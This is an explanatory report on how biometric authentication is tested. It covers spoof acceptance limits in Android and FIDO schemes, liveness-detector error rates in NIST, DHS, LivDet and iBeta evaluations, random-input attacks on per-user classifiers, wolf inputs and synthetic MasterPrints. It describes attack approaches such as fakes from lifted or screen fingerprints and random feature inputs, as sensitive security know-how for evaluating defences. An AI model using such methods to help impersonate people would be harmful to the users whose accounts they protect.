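In the test phase, the tester enrols at least ten different people and makes at least ten unlock attempts with a fake of each. If *E* is the number of enrolled people, *U* the number of attempts per person and *S<sub>i</sub>* the number of successful unlocks with the fake of person *i*, then

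$$\mathrm{SAR}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{E}S_i}{U\times E}\times 100\%$$

With ten people and ten attempts each, seven unlocks give a SAR of 7 per cent. The rate is the same whether seven people's fakes worked once each or one person's fake worked seven times out of ten. In the second case most users are safe but one is at serious risk, so a buyer would benefit from asking for each person's results.

A hundred attempts is also a small sample. The guide lists how many attempts per person the tester needs for a given margin of error, from 97 for ten percentage points to 9,595 for one. It recommends aiming for five points, which takes 385 attempts per person. With ten people and 30 seconds an attempt, that is about 32 hours of work. Even then, according to the guide, a measured rate of 7 per cent could reflect a true rate anywhere from 2 to 12 per cent.

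The table appears to assume the worst case, in which half of all attempts succeed, so the margin of error should be narrower at low success rates. But the calculation also treats attempts as independent, and repeated attempts with the same fake are not. A fake that fails nine times will probably fail the tenth. The number of people and fakes therefore matters more than the total number of attempts.

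### Where the copy comes from

Matsumoto and colleagues made fake fingers both with and without the fingerprint owner's help. Android's guide requires testers to work from fingerprints lifted off another surface. They may also use a mould that the target helped to make.

A fake finger made from a lifted print is a fairer test of what a thief could do than one made from a mould. Someone who steals a phone has only the prints the owner left behind, which are often partial or smudged. A mould requires the owner to press a finger into it and captures the whole fingertip cleanly, an advantage real attackers rarely have. If moulded fakes produce a SAR of 20 per cent, a customer can't tell how much of that is due to the mould.

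The lifted print also has a weakness, because the result depends on how well the laboratory lifts and restores prints. Poor work makes products look safer than they are. The validity rule helps by excluding fakes that can't match, but it doesn't distinguish a barely adequate copy from an excellent one. A maker that wants a cautious estimate of security may reasonably prefer the mould, as long as it reports that it used one.

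Other procedures are less strict about the source of the print. The FIDO Alliance lets a laboratory take it from a mark left on a surface or from a second fingerprint scanner used by the volunteer. *No Thumbs Up in Pictures* used a photograph of the fingertip and had inexperienced people make the fakes. For faces, under Android's guide, the tester photographs the target in the same lighting, at the same angle and from the same distance as at enrolment. An attacker with only a holiday picture from social media would probably do worse, so a face SAR of 7 per cent and a fingerprint SAR of 7 per cent don't come from equally realistic attacks.

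### What the rules allow

The table gives the highest permitted FAR and the highest permitted acceptance rate for fakes, and the last column is the second divided by the first. Class 3 is the strongest of Android's three classes. In the FIDO Alliance's scheme, a plus sign marks the two levels that require the larger group of test subjects.

| Scheme | FAR limit | Limit for fakes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
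| Android Class 3 | 0.002% (1 in 50,000) | 7% | 3,500 |
| Android Class 2 | 0.002% | 20% | 10,000 |
| Android Class 1 | 0.002% | 30% | 15,000 |
| FIDO Level 1 | 1% | 15% | 15 |
| FIDO Level 1+ | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 15% | 1,500 |
| FIDO Level 2 | 1% | 7% | 7 |
| FIDO Level 2+ | 0.01% | 7% | 700 |

A phone in Android's strongest class may therefore accept a good fake 3,500 times as often as it accepts a stranger. Google lets apps use such a sensor to release the cryptographic keys that protect their data, and the phone may go up to 72 hours without requiring the PIN. A Class 2 sensor can't release those keys, and the phone must require the PIN at least once a day.

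The ratio shows how misleading the FAR can be, but it is a poor way to compare products. FIDO Levels 2 and 2+ have the same limit for fakes, yet the ratio is 7 at Level 2 and 700 at Level 2+, because Level 2's FAR limit is a hundred times higher. A maker could improve its ratio by accepting more strangers. The limits are also maximums, so a particular phone may do much better on either rate. The 7 per cent applies only once an attacker has obtained the trait and made a valid fake, whereas a stranger only has to present their own finger.

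Android's 7 per cent limit applies to the average over all species, but an attacker can choose the most effective one. For Class 3 the guide also allows up to 7 per cent for species that take little time and skill to make (Level A) and 20 per cent for more demanding ones (Level B). The limit for any single species is 40 per cent, although the guide strongly recommends staying below 7 per cent. If one of ten species got in 40 per cent of the time and each of the other nine 3 per cent, the average would be 6.7 per cent and the phone would pass. An attacker who knew which species worked best would get in two times out of five. The result for the worst species is therefore more useful to a buyer than the phone's class.

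The FIDO Alliance is stricter on this point, requiring each species to meet the limit separately. Its laboratories test six Level A and eight Level B species. With 15 enrolled people, the laboratory makes 210 fakes and conducts ten transactions with each, which gives the 2,100 transactions in Elan's result. A species passes the 7 per cent limit if at most 10 of its 150 transactions succeed, and the 15 per cent limit if at most 22 do. Four of the Level B species must suit the product's sensor technology, so the laboratory can't use the same set of fakes on every product. A separate certificate for checking faces against identity documents sets limits of 7 per cent for each species and 4 per cent over all of them.

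The limits for Levels 1 to 2+ come from version 4.1 of the Alliance's requirements. Version 5.0 changes the face certificate. Biometric Update reports that at Level 2 the new version requires more test subjects and lower error rates for both strangers and genuine users, to bring the scheme closer to the US government's guidelines on digital identity.

Even where Android and the FIDO Alliance both set the limit at 7 per cent, they count different things. Android counts single attempts and leaves out any in which the phone gets too little data to try a match. The Alliance counts whole transactions and includes those in which the sensor fails to respond, because a system may react that way to a fake it has detected. Suppose a laboratory presents one species of fake 150 times, with one attempt per transaction. The sensor fails to get a usable reading 50 times, refuses 90 fakes and accepts 10.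 The Alliance's rate, the IAPAR, is 10 out of 150, or 6.7 per cent, which is within the limit. Android's rate, the SAR, is 10 out of 100, or 10 per cent, which is above its Class 3 limit.

When a transaction allows several attempts, the Alliance's method gives fakes a higher success rate than Android's, because a fake that fails twice and succeeds on the third try counts as one success out of one for the Alliance and one out of three for Android. But the Alliance's laboratories let the presentation of the fake vary naturally over the ten transactions, while Android's testers look for the best angle and keep using it, which should give Android the higher rate for the same face system.

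## Reading the results of spoof-detection tests

Presentation attack detection (PAD) stops many fakes that a matcher alone would accept, and makers who add it usually advertise the share of fakes it stops. That share is as easy to misread as a false accept rate (FAR), because it depends on which fakes the testers used and how many honest users the detector turned away.

### Two error rates and a threshold

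A liveness detector's attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks it classifies as genuine, and its bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations it classifies as attacks. Neither rate involves the matcher, so a system's APCER is normally higher than its IAPAR, which counts only the attacks that get past the detector and also match the target.

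Most detectors give each image a score for how suspicious it looks and call it an attack if the score reaches a threshold *T*. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a NIST study of face detectors, write the two rates as

$$\mathrm{BPCER}(T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H(b_i-T)\qquad \mathrm{APCER}(T)=1-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}H(p_i-T)$$

The *b<sub>i</sub>* are the scores of *N* genuine images, and the *p<sub>i</sub>* are the scores of *P* attacks. *H*(*x*) is 1 if *x* is zero or more and 0 otherwise, so each sum counts the images that the detector classifies as attacks. Raising *T* lowers the BPCER and raises the APCER. A detector that classified every image as an attack would have a perfect APCER of 0 and a BPCER of 100 per cent.

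Researchers have run LivDet, a fingerprint liveness competition, since 2009. In *LivDet2025*, Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2026) report that one detector in the competition, which worked on photographs of fingers, missed only 0.12 per cent of the fakes photographed with a Huawei phone but also rejected 93 per cent of the real fingers.

A small change in the BPCER can greatly change the APCER. On one type of attack in the NIST test, an algorithm from the company CyberLink missed 52 per cent of the fakes when its threshold rejected 1 per cent of genuine images, but only 1 per cent of the fakes when its threshold rejected 3.5 per cent of genuine images. An APCER is therefore incomplete without its BPCER, just as a FAR is incomplete without its false reject rate.

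The right threshold depends on the use. Ngan and colleagues suggest that an automated border gate, which handles large numbers of mostly honest travellers, should keep its BPCER low, while a bank may accept more false alarms to keep its APCER low. They therefore report each algorithm's APCER at a BPCER of 1 per cent for uses like the gate, and its BPCER at an APCER of 1 per cent for uses like the bank.

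Testers can also combine security and convenience in one number for the whole system. The *Attestation Letter* (2025) from Idiap, a Swiss research institute that tests biometric products, defines the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR) as the IAPAR plus the false non-match rate, the share of comparisons between two samples of the same person that the system wrongly refuses. At LivDet in 2025, an entry called UNIFESP had the lowest IAPAR, 0.22 per cent, but refused 99.7 per cent of genuine comparisons, so its RIAPAR was 99.9 per cent. An entry called jiiov accepted 16.5 per cent of the fakes and refused 19.2 per cent of genuine comparisons, for a much lower RIAPAR of 35.6 per cent. RIAPAR gives both errors equal weight, which few operators would do.

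### NIST's test of 82 face detectors

NIST's study is the baseline for software that checks ordinary face images for fakes. In early 2023, 45 developers submitted 82 algorithms, and NIST ran them on stored pictures of about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations. All 82 checked for impersonation, in which someone tries to pass as another person. Only 27 also checked for evasion, in which someone tries to avoid being recognized, for example by a casino that has banned them.

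The table gives the lowest error rates any algorithm reached on selected types of attack. NIST described only the types that several developers could detect well. It identified the rest only by number, so that developers could not tune their products to them.

| Attack | Lowest APCER at 1% BPCER | Lowest BPCER at 1% APCER |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation: silicone mask | 0% | 0.03% |
| Impersonation: photograph, on paper or a screen | 0% | 0.01% |
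| Impersonation: the same, edges cropped out | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Impersonation: undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Impersonation: undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Impersonation: undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20% |
| Evasion: undisclosed type 4 | 62% | 19% |

The easiest way to attack a face system is to print a picture from social media or show it on a tablet, and a good detector removes most of that danger. Four algorithms missed none of NIST's 1,417 such attacks while rejecting 1 per cent of genuine images. Chingovska and colleagues' matchers, which had no detector, accepted about nine in ten fakes of this kind.

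The bottom two rows show how much a result depends on what the developer built the software to detect. On the same 619 images, CyberLink's best algorithm missed 13 per cent when it was looking for impersonation and 63 per cent when it was looking for evasion, slightly worse than the best evasion result in the table.

No single product achieved all the results in the table, because each row may come from a different algorithm. Kakao Brain's algorithm was the best on type 1, missing 7 per cent of attacks, but it was not among the ten best on type 4, so it missed about 59 per cent or more of those. In NIST's detailed results, each of the 82 algorithms missed at least 18 per cent of attacks in at least one impersonation type at a BPCER of 1 per cent.

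An average would hide how much miss rates vary between types of fake. CyberLink's best algorithm missed 18 per cent of type 1, 1 per cent of silicone masks, 13 per cent of type 4 and 1.2 per cent of type 7. Pooling the images from these four types gives a miss rate of only 5 per cent, because type 7 supplied 4,573 of the 6,518 images. A tester can lower the pooled rate by adding more pictures of an easily detected fake. As with Android's limits for fakes, the relevant figure for security is the miss rate for the worst type, here 18 per cent.

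Cropping out the edges of the paper or tablet, and the hands holding it, raised error rates for all the algorithms. The best one still missed only 0.5 per cent of the cropped photographs. But an algorithm from Alice Biometrics that had missed none of the uncropped photographs fell out of the top ten, so it must have missed about 6 per cent or more. Some detectors had evidently relied more on the frame or the fingers than on the face. An attacker can remove those clues by holding the tablet closer to the camera.

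Other conditions of the test also made it easier than real use. Every type of attack was already in the public domain, so developers could have prepared for all of them. The subjects were cooperative, with neutral expressions and faces near the centre of the picture. Easy genuine images lower the measured APCER as well as the BPCER, because NIST set each threshold to reject 1 per cent of them. If real customers in dim rooms get higher spoof scores, an operator who wants to keep rejecting only 1 per cent must loosen the threshold, which lets in more fakes.

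In other respects the test understated what the technology can do. The algorithms received only a stored image, usually a single still, so they could not use a depth camera or have the person turn their head. Some did much better with video. To keep its APCER at 1 per cent, one from Kasikorn Labs had to reject 19 per cent of genuine stills but only 2 per cent of genuine videos, although NIST had only 79 attack videos for this comparison. Adding together the scores of four of the better algorithms also gave better results than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation. The detectors must therefore have made partly different mistakes, and an operator can gain from using more than one.

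### Tests with volunteers and phones

The US Department of Homeland Security has tested liveness detection under conditions closer to a real identity check. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes the department's 2024 demonstration, which involved 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. Of the 21 systems the department chose, six were active (the user has to do something, such as turn their head) and 15 were passive (the software judges an ordinary selfie).

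Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2 per cent of printed and on-screen photographs, and the worst missed 88 per cent. A buyer who knows only that a product "has liveness detection" therefore can't tell whether it stops nearly all photographs or only 12 per cent of them.

Error rates for honest users also varied widely between systems. The median passive system made no errors with them, while the median active system accepted only 85 per cent and the worst active system 41 per cent. Active systems wrongly rejected 9 per cent of people aged 18 to 45 and 20 per cent of those aged 46 and over, so a single BPCER can hide a much higher error rate among older customers.

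Systems with a perfect APCER still differed in BPCER. According to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, ID R&D's passive system rejected no more than 3 per cent of genuine users on two of the three phones in the test. The other passive system that stopped every attack rejected more than 3 per cent on all three.

The department repeated the exercise in 2025, in the liveness track of its Remote Identity Validation Rally, and published the results in March 2026. The test, described in Paravision (2026), covered 18 systems, six active and 12 passive, with 645 volunteers and three models of phone. Class A attacks were cheap ones such as printed photographs and screens, class B attacks took moderate effort and included masks and cut-out photographs, and class C attacks needed special hardware or more money.

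Incode, an identity company that entered an active and a passive system, explains that the published APCER is the rate for the worst kind of attack within the worst class.

By this measure, only one of the 12 passive systems met the department's limit for attacks, compared with three of the six active systems. The table shows some of the systems whose makers have identified themselves.

| System | Worst-case APCER | BPCER |
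|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Incode (passive) | about 14% | under 5% |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | 6% |

Incode's APCER is an estimate. Its passive system came second to Paravision's, and Paravision puts the runner-up's error rate at eight times its own.

Identy.io's system accepted no attacks, but it rejected 6 per cent of genuine users, just over the department's limit of 5 per cent. The company's statement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), reports a rejection rate (BPCER) of 3.4 per cent on Android phones and one percentage point over the limit on iPhones, so the 6 per cent figure is the iPhone result.

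Whether Identy.io's result is better than Paravision's depends on how many attackers a bank faces and how much it loses to each one it lets in. Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 applicants are attackers who use the fake that works best against its system. Identy.io's system would let in none of them and turn away about 600 honest applicants, while Paravision's would let in about two and turn away about 50. Honest applicants can try again or visit a branch, so a bank that loses a large sum to each impostor might still prefer Identy.io.

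The classes rank attacks by cost, not by how well they work. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that the passive system from Aware, a biometrics company, stopped every class C attack. It still failed to meet the department's limit, so it must have failed on a cheaper attack. A product that stops an expensive mask may be weak against a cut-out photograph, so a buyer should ask for the results on every kind of attack.

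The list of attacks also needs updating. Kimery (2026) reported in September that DHS is extending its RIVR tests to deepfakes and AI-generated IDs.

### Fakes the detector has not met

Developers usually train a detector on genuine and fake traits, so it may learn the traces that one material leaves, such as the bubbles in a particular glue, and miss a fake made from something else. LivDet's organisers recognised this risk in their own competition. According to *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (2022), they used essentially the same materials in the first three editions, so entrants may have tuned their software to those materials. In 2015 the organisers added test materials that entrants had not received for training, and from 2017 they used different materials for training and testing.

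A new way of making fakes can cause the same problem as a new material. Casula, Micheletto and colleagues (2021) tested 23 algorithms against one such method in *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* and found that it particularly affected the results.

The 2025 competition shows how large the loss can be. Orrù and colleagues supplied no training data and let entrants choose their own. They made some fake fingers in the traditional way, from moulds into which the owner had pressed a finger. They made others with ScreenSpoof, which starts from a photograph of a fingerprint left on a phone screen. The table gives the results for jiiov, the entry that best separated real fingers from fakes. Its BPCER was between 0.8 and 2 per cent in every row.

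| Scanner | How the fakes were made | Missed by the detector (APCER) | Accepted by the whole system (IAPAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermalog | Mould, with the owner's help | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Dermalog | ScreenSpoof | 46.5% | 25.9% |
| GreenBit | Mould, with the owner's help | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| GreenBit | ScreenSpoof | 49.3% | 30.5% |

ScreenSpoof fakes start from a fingerprint on a phone screen, and the detector missed about seven times as many of them as moulded fakes. The matcher rejected some of the fakes that the detector missed, but the whole system still accepted between a quarter and a third of them. The system therefore looked several times safer when tested with moulded fakes than with ScreenSpoof fakes, even though testers may choose moulds to get a cautious estimate of security.

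The other two entries for these scanners also did worse on ScreenSpoof fakes when the organisers scored the detectors alone. Dermalog's entry missed 1.2 per cent of moulded fakes and 40 per cent of ScreenSpoof fakes on the company's own scanner. UNIFESP's miss rate on that scanner rose less, from 8 to 13 per cent, but its entry also rejected 13 per cent of real fingers.

Orrù and colleagues conclude that detecting unknown attacks is still an open problem, but their comparison does not fully isolate the effect of novelty. The developers of jiiov trained it on six earlier LivDet collections, synthetic images and their own data, so some ScreenSpoof fakes may not have been new to it. ScreenSpoof fakes may also be harder to detect. Either way, a low APCER on fakes made by one method gives a buyer little evidence that the system will detect fakes made by the next.

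A spoof detector may also reject honest users when their phone model was missing from its training data. One detector was at least 95 per cent accurate on two iPhones and a Samsung Galaxy, all of which were in its training data, but it rejected 93 per cent of real fingers on a Huawei phone, which was not.

Speech researchers test detectors on unseen attacks in a similar way. ASVspoof is a series of competitions in detecting synthetic and converted speech, and its fifth edition uses 32 kinds of attack. According to *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), developers train on eight kinds and adjust their systems on another eight, and the organisers score them on the remaining 16. Those 16 include adversarial attacks, in which the attacker alters the sound specifically to mislead a detector. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification*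 (2025) notes that the organisers also compressed the test recordings in various ways to mimic transmission by a telephone network or an app.

Some of what the detectors learned carried over to new attacks. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attacks significantly compromised the organisers' baseline systems and that the entries brought substantial improvements. The full analysis of 53 teams, also titled *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), found that many systems performed well, but that performance fell under adversarial attacks and when a neural network had encoded the speech. Neural encoding may make detection harder because the network regenerates the sound, much as a speech synthesiser does, leaving traces like those in synthetic speech even in a real person's voice.

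A detector that handles the newest voice-cloning software may still miss speech from older synthesisers. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) tests a system that combines speaker recognition and spoof detection on the same data. The system's scores for genuine speech overlapped with its scores for six adversarial attacks and for MaryTTS, an older open-source speech synthesiser.

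### What a certificate of zero successes covers

Many makers advertise a certificate showing that a laboratory failed to fool their product. The best-known certificates for face liveness come from iBeta, an American testing laboratory, which tests at three levels of difficulty. iBeta's *Verigram PAD Level 1 Confirmation Letter* (2026) describes attacks that use simple, readily available methods, with at most eight hours for each kind of fake. Level 2 allows mid-level methods and 24 hours, and Level 3 allows high-level methods and 56 hours.

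iBeta's *Incode PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026) shows what such a certificate establishes. The testers made fakes of three species and presented each one 150 times to a Samsung Galaxy S23 and 150 times to an iPhone 16. None of the 900 attacks got past the detector, so the APCER was 0 per cent. Those 900 failures don't prove that the true rate is zero, but they do show that testers with weeks to work and elaborate fakes could not find an easy way in.

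iBeta describes its subjects as "cooperative", but here the word means that they willingly supplied any biometric sample the testers asked for, including high-quality pictures of their faces. A criminal working from a blurred holiday photograph would have a harder time. This kind of cooperation makes the test tougher on the product, whereas the cooperative poses in NIST's test made it easier.

The result applies only to what iBeta tested. For Incode, that was version 1.0 of two applications, each on one phone model. iBeta's *Yoti PAD Level 3 Confirmation Letter* (2026) covers one application running in the Safari browser on one iPhone 16 Pro, so it provides no evidence about Android phones. According to Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometric PAD compliance letter listing to help buyers*, iBeta stresses that its confirmation does not extend to updates or to different versions of similar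 products. The letters also cover only whether the detector mistook a fake for a live person. They don't cover injection attacks, which bypass the camera, or strangers who resemble the target.

The letters also leave out the BPCER, which iBeta gives in a separate final report. Buyers should ask for it, but should not assume that it will be the same in use. iBeta's *Identy PAD Level 2 Conformance Letter* (2025) reports that none of 1,500 attacks on Identy.io's product succeeded, and Identy.io says that its BPCER was also 0 per cent. By the procedure in the letter, iBeta made about 500 genuine presentations. The Rally later measured a BPCER of 3.4 per cent on Android phones, and at that rate about 17 of the 500 should have failed. The Rally may have tested a different version, but the gap is more likely to have arisen because its 645 volunteers were more varied than the people who presented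 their faces to iBeta.

A certificate and an independent test can also give conflicting results on attacks. Incode's passive system failed to meet the department's limit in the Rally, and two to three months later its product passed iBeta's Level 3 without letting in any fakes. Incode attributes the change to retraining. That may be right, but the three types of fake used in the Level 3 test may not have included the type that worked in the Rally.

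The level on a certificate is most useful as a rough measure of the effort an attacker would need. A sponsored article, Biometric Update's *Yoti’s passive biometric liveness detection first to pass iBeta Level 3*, counts 108 companies that had passed Level 1 and 66 that had passed Level 2. According to the article, a product must stop at least 95 per cent of attacks with each species of spoof to pass Level 3, so it can pass without a perfect score. Robin Tombs, Yoti's chief executive, says that Level 2 doesn't stop expert attackers with masks that cost more than $300. He was promoting his company's Level 3 pass, but the time limits in iBeta's letters support his general point. A Level 1 certificate is reasonable evidence for a website that wants to stop children from passing an age check with a photograph of an adult, but weak evidence for a bank whose attackers can spend a month and several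 thousand dollars on one mask.

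## Testing inputs that never came from a person at a sensor

A certificate for liveness detection covers what somebody holds up to a camera or presses on a sensor. An attacker who can send data straight to the software behind the sensor has far more options, because the data need not show a face or a finger. Tests with volunteers or fakes don't measure how the software handles such data.

### A perfect score with half the inputs accepted

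Some biometric systems train a separate classifier for each user, which learns a boundary between that user's samples and other people's. *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs* (Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar, 2020) uses a toy example to show a weakness of such classifiers. In the example, a system measures a single feature on a scale from 0 to 1. All the user's samples fall below 0.5 and everyone else's fall above it, so the classifier puts the boundary at 0.5. It then never rejects the user's samples or accepts anyone else's, however many people take part in the test. But an attacker who submits a random number between 0 and 1 has a 50% chance of being accepted.

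The acceptance region is the set of all possible inputs that the system would accept as a given user, whether or not any person could produce them. Zhao and colleagues measure it as a volume. If the system uses *n* features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the possible inputs fill an *n*-dimensional cube with a volume of 1. For a classifier *f*, the acceptance region is

$$A_f=\{x\in[0,1]^n : f(x)=\text{accept}\}$$

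and the chance that *f* accepts a random input is the volume of *A<sub>f</sub>*. In the toy case this is 0.5.

If a user's samples cover half the range of each of 50 features, they fill at most 2<sup>−50</sup> of the cube of possible feature values, less than one part in 10<sup>15</sup>. In Zhao and colleagues' face data, which had 512 features, the average user's samples filled about 6 × 10<sup>−98</sup> of the cube. A classifier that drew its boundary tightly around those samples would almost never accept a random input.

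Training penalises a classifier only for mistakes on the examples it receives, so the boundary need not be tight. Most of the cube contains no examples, and the classifier can assign that empty space to the user without penalty. Even on a single face feature, about a quarter of the range held no samples from the user or anyone else. The false match rate doesn't measure this problem, because other people's samples don't fall in the empty space.

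### Random inputs against 16 systems

To find out how often this happens with real data, Zhao and colleagues rebuilt four kinds of system, which recognise people by their gait (using data from 30 people), touchscreen swipes (35), face (100) or voice (118). For each, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a radial SVM, a random forest and a neural network. An SVM places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The boundary is flat in a linear SVM and can curve in a radial one. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees.

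They measured each system's equal error rate on people's samples in the usual way, then gave each user's classifier a million random inputs. Each cell in the table gives the equal error rate followed by the share of random inputs that the system accepted, both in per cent.

| | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 16 / 24 | 14 / 18 | 9 / 3 | 21.5 / 20 |
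| Swipes | 32.5 / 49 | 26.5 / 41 | 21 / 23 | 32.5 / 30 |
| Face | 5 / 15 | 4 / 1 | 3 / 78 | 9.5 / 10 |
| Voice | 3 / 8 | 2 / 0 | 4 / 1 | 11.5 / 8 |

In nine of the 16 set-ups, the system accepted a larger share of random inputs than of other people. The random forest for faces wrongly accepted 3 per cent of other people but 78 per cent of random inputs, so an attacker who knew only how many features it used would need 1.3 tries on average. The radial SVM had a slightly worse equal error rate on the same faces, 4 per cent, but accepted only 1 per cent of random inputs. A buyer who compared only equal error rates would have chosen the random forest, even though it was far less secure against random inputs.

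Tightening the threshold often didn't help, because the acceptance regions of the two SVMs and some of the neural networks hardly shrank.

Some users are also at much higher risk than the averages suggest. The random forest for voices accepted only 1 per cent of random inputs overall, but one user's classifier accepted nearly all of them. In a simulation with 50 users, Zhao and colleagues made one user's samples more variable. That user's acceptance region grew until it filled almost the whole cube, but the system's overall error rates barely changed. A person whose voice or typing varies a lot from day to day may therefore be easy to impersonate with random data, even if no human impostor could do it easily.

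These attacks assume that the attacker can submit features directly. Some services accept features because they use less bandwidth than images and disclose less about the user. But random inputs also worked when the attacker could submit only a raw image. The researchers generated images of randomly coloured pixels, and the linear SVM accepted 12 per cent of them as the target user. The radial SVM accepted 9 per cent, although it had accepted only 1 per cent of random features. This is probably because the software turned all the noise images into very similar features, in a tiny part of the cube where the classifier had no training examples.

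### Training the classifier to refuse noise

The remedy is to train the classifier on examples from the empty space. For each user, Zhao and colleagues generated as many artificial inputs as the user had genuine training samples, and labelled them as impostors. They drew each feature from a beta distribution on the range from 0 to 1, shaped so that most values fell near the ends, and more often near the end farther from the user's average. To classify these inputs correctly, the classifier has to move its boundary closer to the user's real samples.

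The random forest for faces then accepted practically no random inputs, and its equal error rate stayed at 3 per cent. In 14 of the 16 set-ups, the share of random inputs accepted was now below the equal error rate. (The researchers write 15 in one place and all 16 in another, but their table supports 14.) The exceptions were the linear SVM for faces, which still accepted 11 per cent, and the linear SVM for voices, which accepted 6 per cent. The equal error rate rose in only three set-ups, and the largest rise was from 32.5 to 37.5 per cent.

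Adding artificial features to the training data gave little protection against noise pictures. The linear SVM for faces then accepted 14 per cent of them, slightly more than before. When the researchers also added features from noise pictures, no face or swipe system accepted more than 3 per cent of raw random inputs. Each addition protected against the kind of input it represented, so a developer has to anticipate each kind.

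An attacker can also do better than random guessing. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Garcia and colleagues, who trained a substitute for the target classifier and used it to choose which inputs to try. The attack succeeded up to 93 per cent of the time against a system with a false match rate of zero. A low acceptance rate for random inputs is therefore only a minimum requirement.

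The 78 per cent figure depends on training a classifier for each user. Many current face systems instead compare the distance between two sets of features with a threshold, as Paik and Hwang (2026) describe in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*. Such a system accepts only inputs close to the stored record, so its acceptance region is tiny. When Zhao and colleagues tested a matcher of this kind on simulated data, it accepted almost no random inputs, but it made more errors on people than the classifiers did.

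### One input that matches many users

Against a distance matcher, an attacker who knows nothing about the target needs an input that lies close to many people's records at once. Une, Otsuka and Imai called such an input a wolf, extending the older term for a person who is good at impersonating others. Their wolves include artificial inputs that no person could produce. Inuma and colleagues restate their measure, the wolf attack probability (WAP), which in the notation of the false match rate is

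$$\mathrm{WAP}=\max_{w\in\mathcal{A}}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v}P\big(d(s_w,t_v)<\tau\big)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of all possible samples, including artificial ones, and *s<sub>w</sub>* is what the system extracts from the sample *w*. The false match rate is an average over both impostors and targets, while the WAP is an average over targets only, using the single most successful input. It describes an attacker who knows the algorithm completely but knows nothing about the victim's biometrics.

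Suppose a system has 1,000 users and a false match rate of 1 in 50,000 among people, and one strange pattern of ridges matches 200 of the users. The wolf attack probability (WAP) is then at least 20 per cent. The pattern never enters the test unless a volunteer has it, so the measured rate stays at 1 in 50,000.

No laboratory can try every possible input, so in practice a search for wolves gives only a lower bound on the WAP. If the search finds none, the system may be safe or the search may have missed them.

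Inuma and colleagues blame the fixed threshold, which treats all inputs alike even though some lie closer to the population's records than others. They propose tightening the threshold for each input until less than a chosen share of all users' records, say 1 in 10,000, would match. A wolf then faces a very strict threshold, and they prove that the WAP stays below the chosen share. The proof requires complete knowledge of how everyone's records are distributed around every possible input, which no operator has. Better estimates of that distribution lower the WAP but take more work.

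John Daugman's iris recognition method already does something similar by requiring a closer match when less of the iris is visible. Inuma and colleagues consider it a partial solution. Their adjustment complements the score normalisation that Bustard and colleagues proposed, which depends on the enrolled user and not on the input.

### Master fingerprints

Phones are a natural place to look for wolves, inputs that match many different users, because their small fingerprint sensors read only part of a finger and so get a less distinctive pattern. To avoid rejecting the owner, the phone also stores several partial prints of each finger and accepts a match with any of them. Roy, Memon and Ross (2019), in *MasterPrint Attack Resistance*, identify the many stored prints as the main weakness. A partial print that matches few of the stored prints can still match at least one print for a large share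 of users.

A MasterPrint is a real or synthetic partial fingerprint that matches many different users. NYU Tandon's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?* reports that in the original study, synthetic MasterPrints matched between 26 and 65 per cent of users within five attempts, depending on how many partial prints the system stored for each user. The study simulated these attacks on stored data and did not attempt to unlock phones.

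The early synthetic MasterPrints were only lists of the points where ridges end or split. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) produced complete images, which an attacker could in principle turn into a fake finger. They trained a neural network to generate fingerprint images, then searched for the one that matched the most people. They had 12 partial prints from each of 720 people, and used half of the people for the search and the other half for the test.

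The table shows the share of people matched at three settings of VeriFinger, a commercial matcher. The second column, calculated here as 1 − (1 − FMR)<sup>12</sup>, is roughly the chance that a stranger's finger would match at least one of 12 stored prints if the comparisons were independent.

| FMR for one comparison | Stranger's finger | One MasterPrint | Five MasterPrints in turn | One DeepMasterPrint |
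|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 33.4% | 77.9% | 76.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 6.6% | 30.7% | 22.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 1.1% |

At a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, a single DeepMasterPrint matched more than a fifth of the people, 225 times that rate. But storing 12 prints per person already raises a stranger's chance of matching about twelvefold, so the image itself accounts for a factor of about 19.

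The advantage shrinks if the attacker optimises for the wrong matcher or the target matcher is set to a low FMR. The version that Bontrager and colleagues built from phone-style sensor images matched 2.8 and 3.6 per cent of people on two matchers it had not been optimised for, again at an FMR of 0.1 per cent. At an FMR of 0.01 per cent on VeriFinger, it matched 6.9 per cent of the search group but 1.1 per cent of the test group (four of 360 people).

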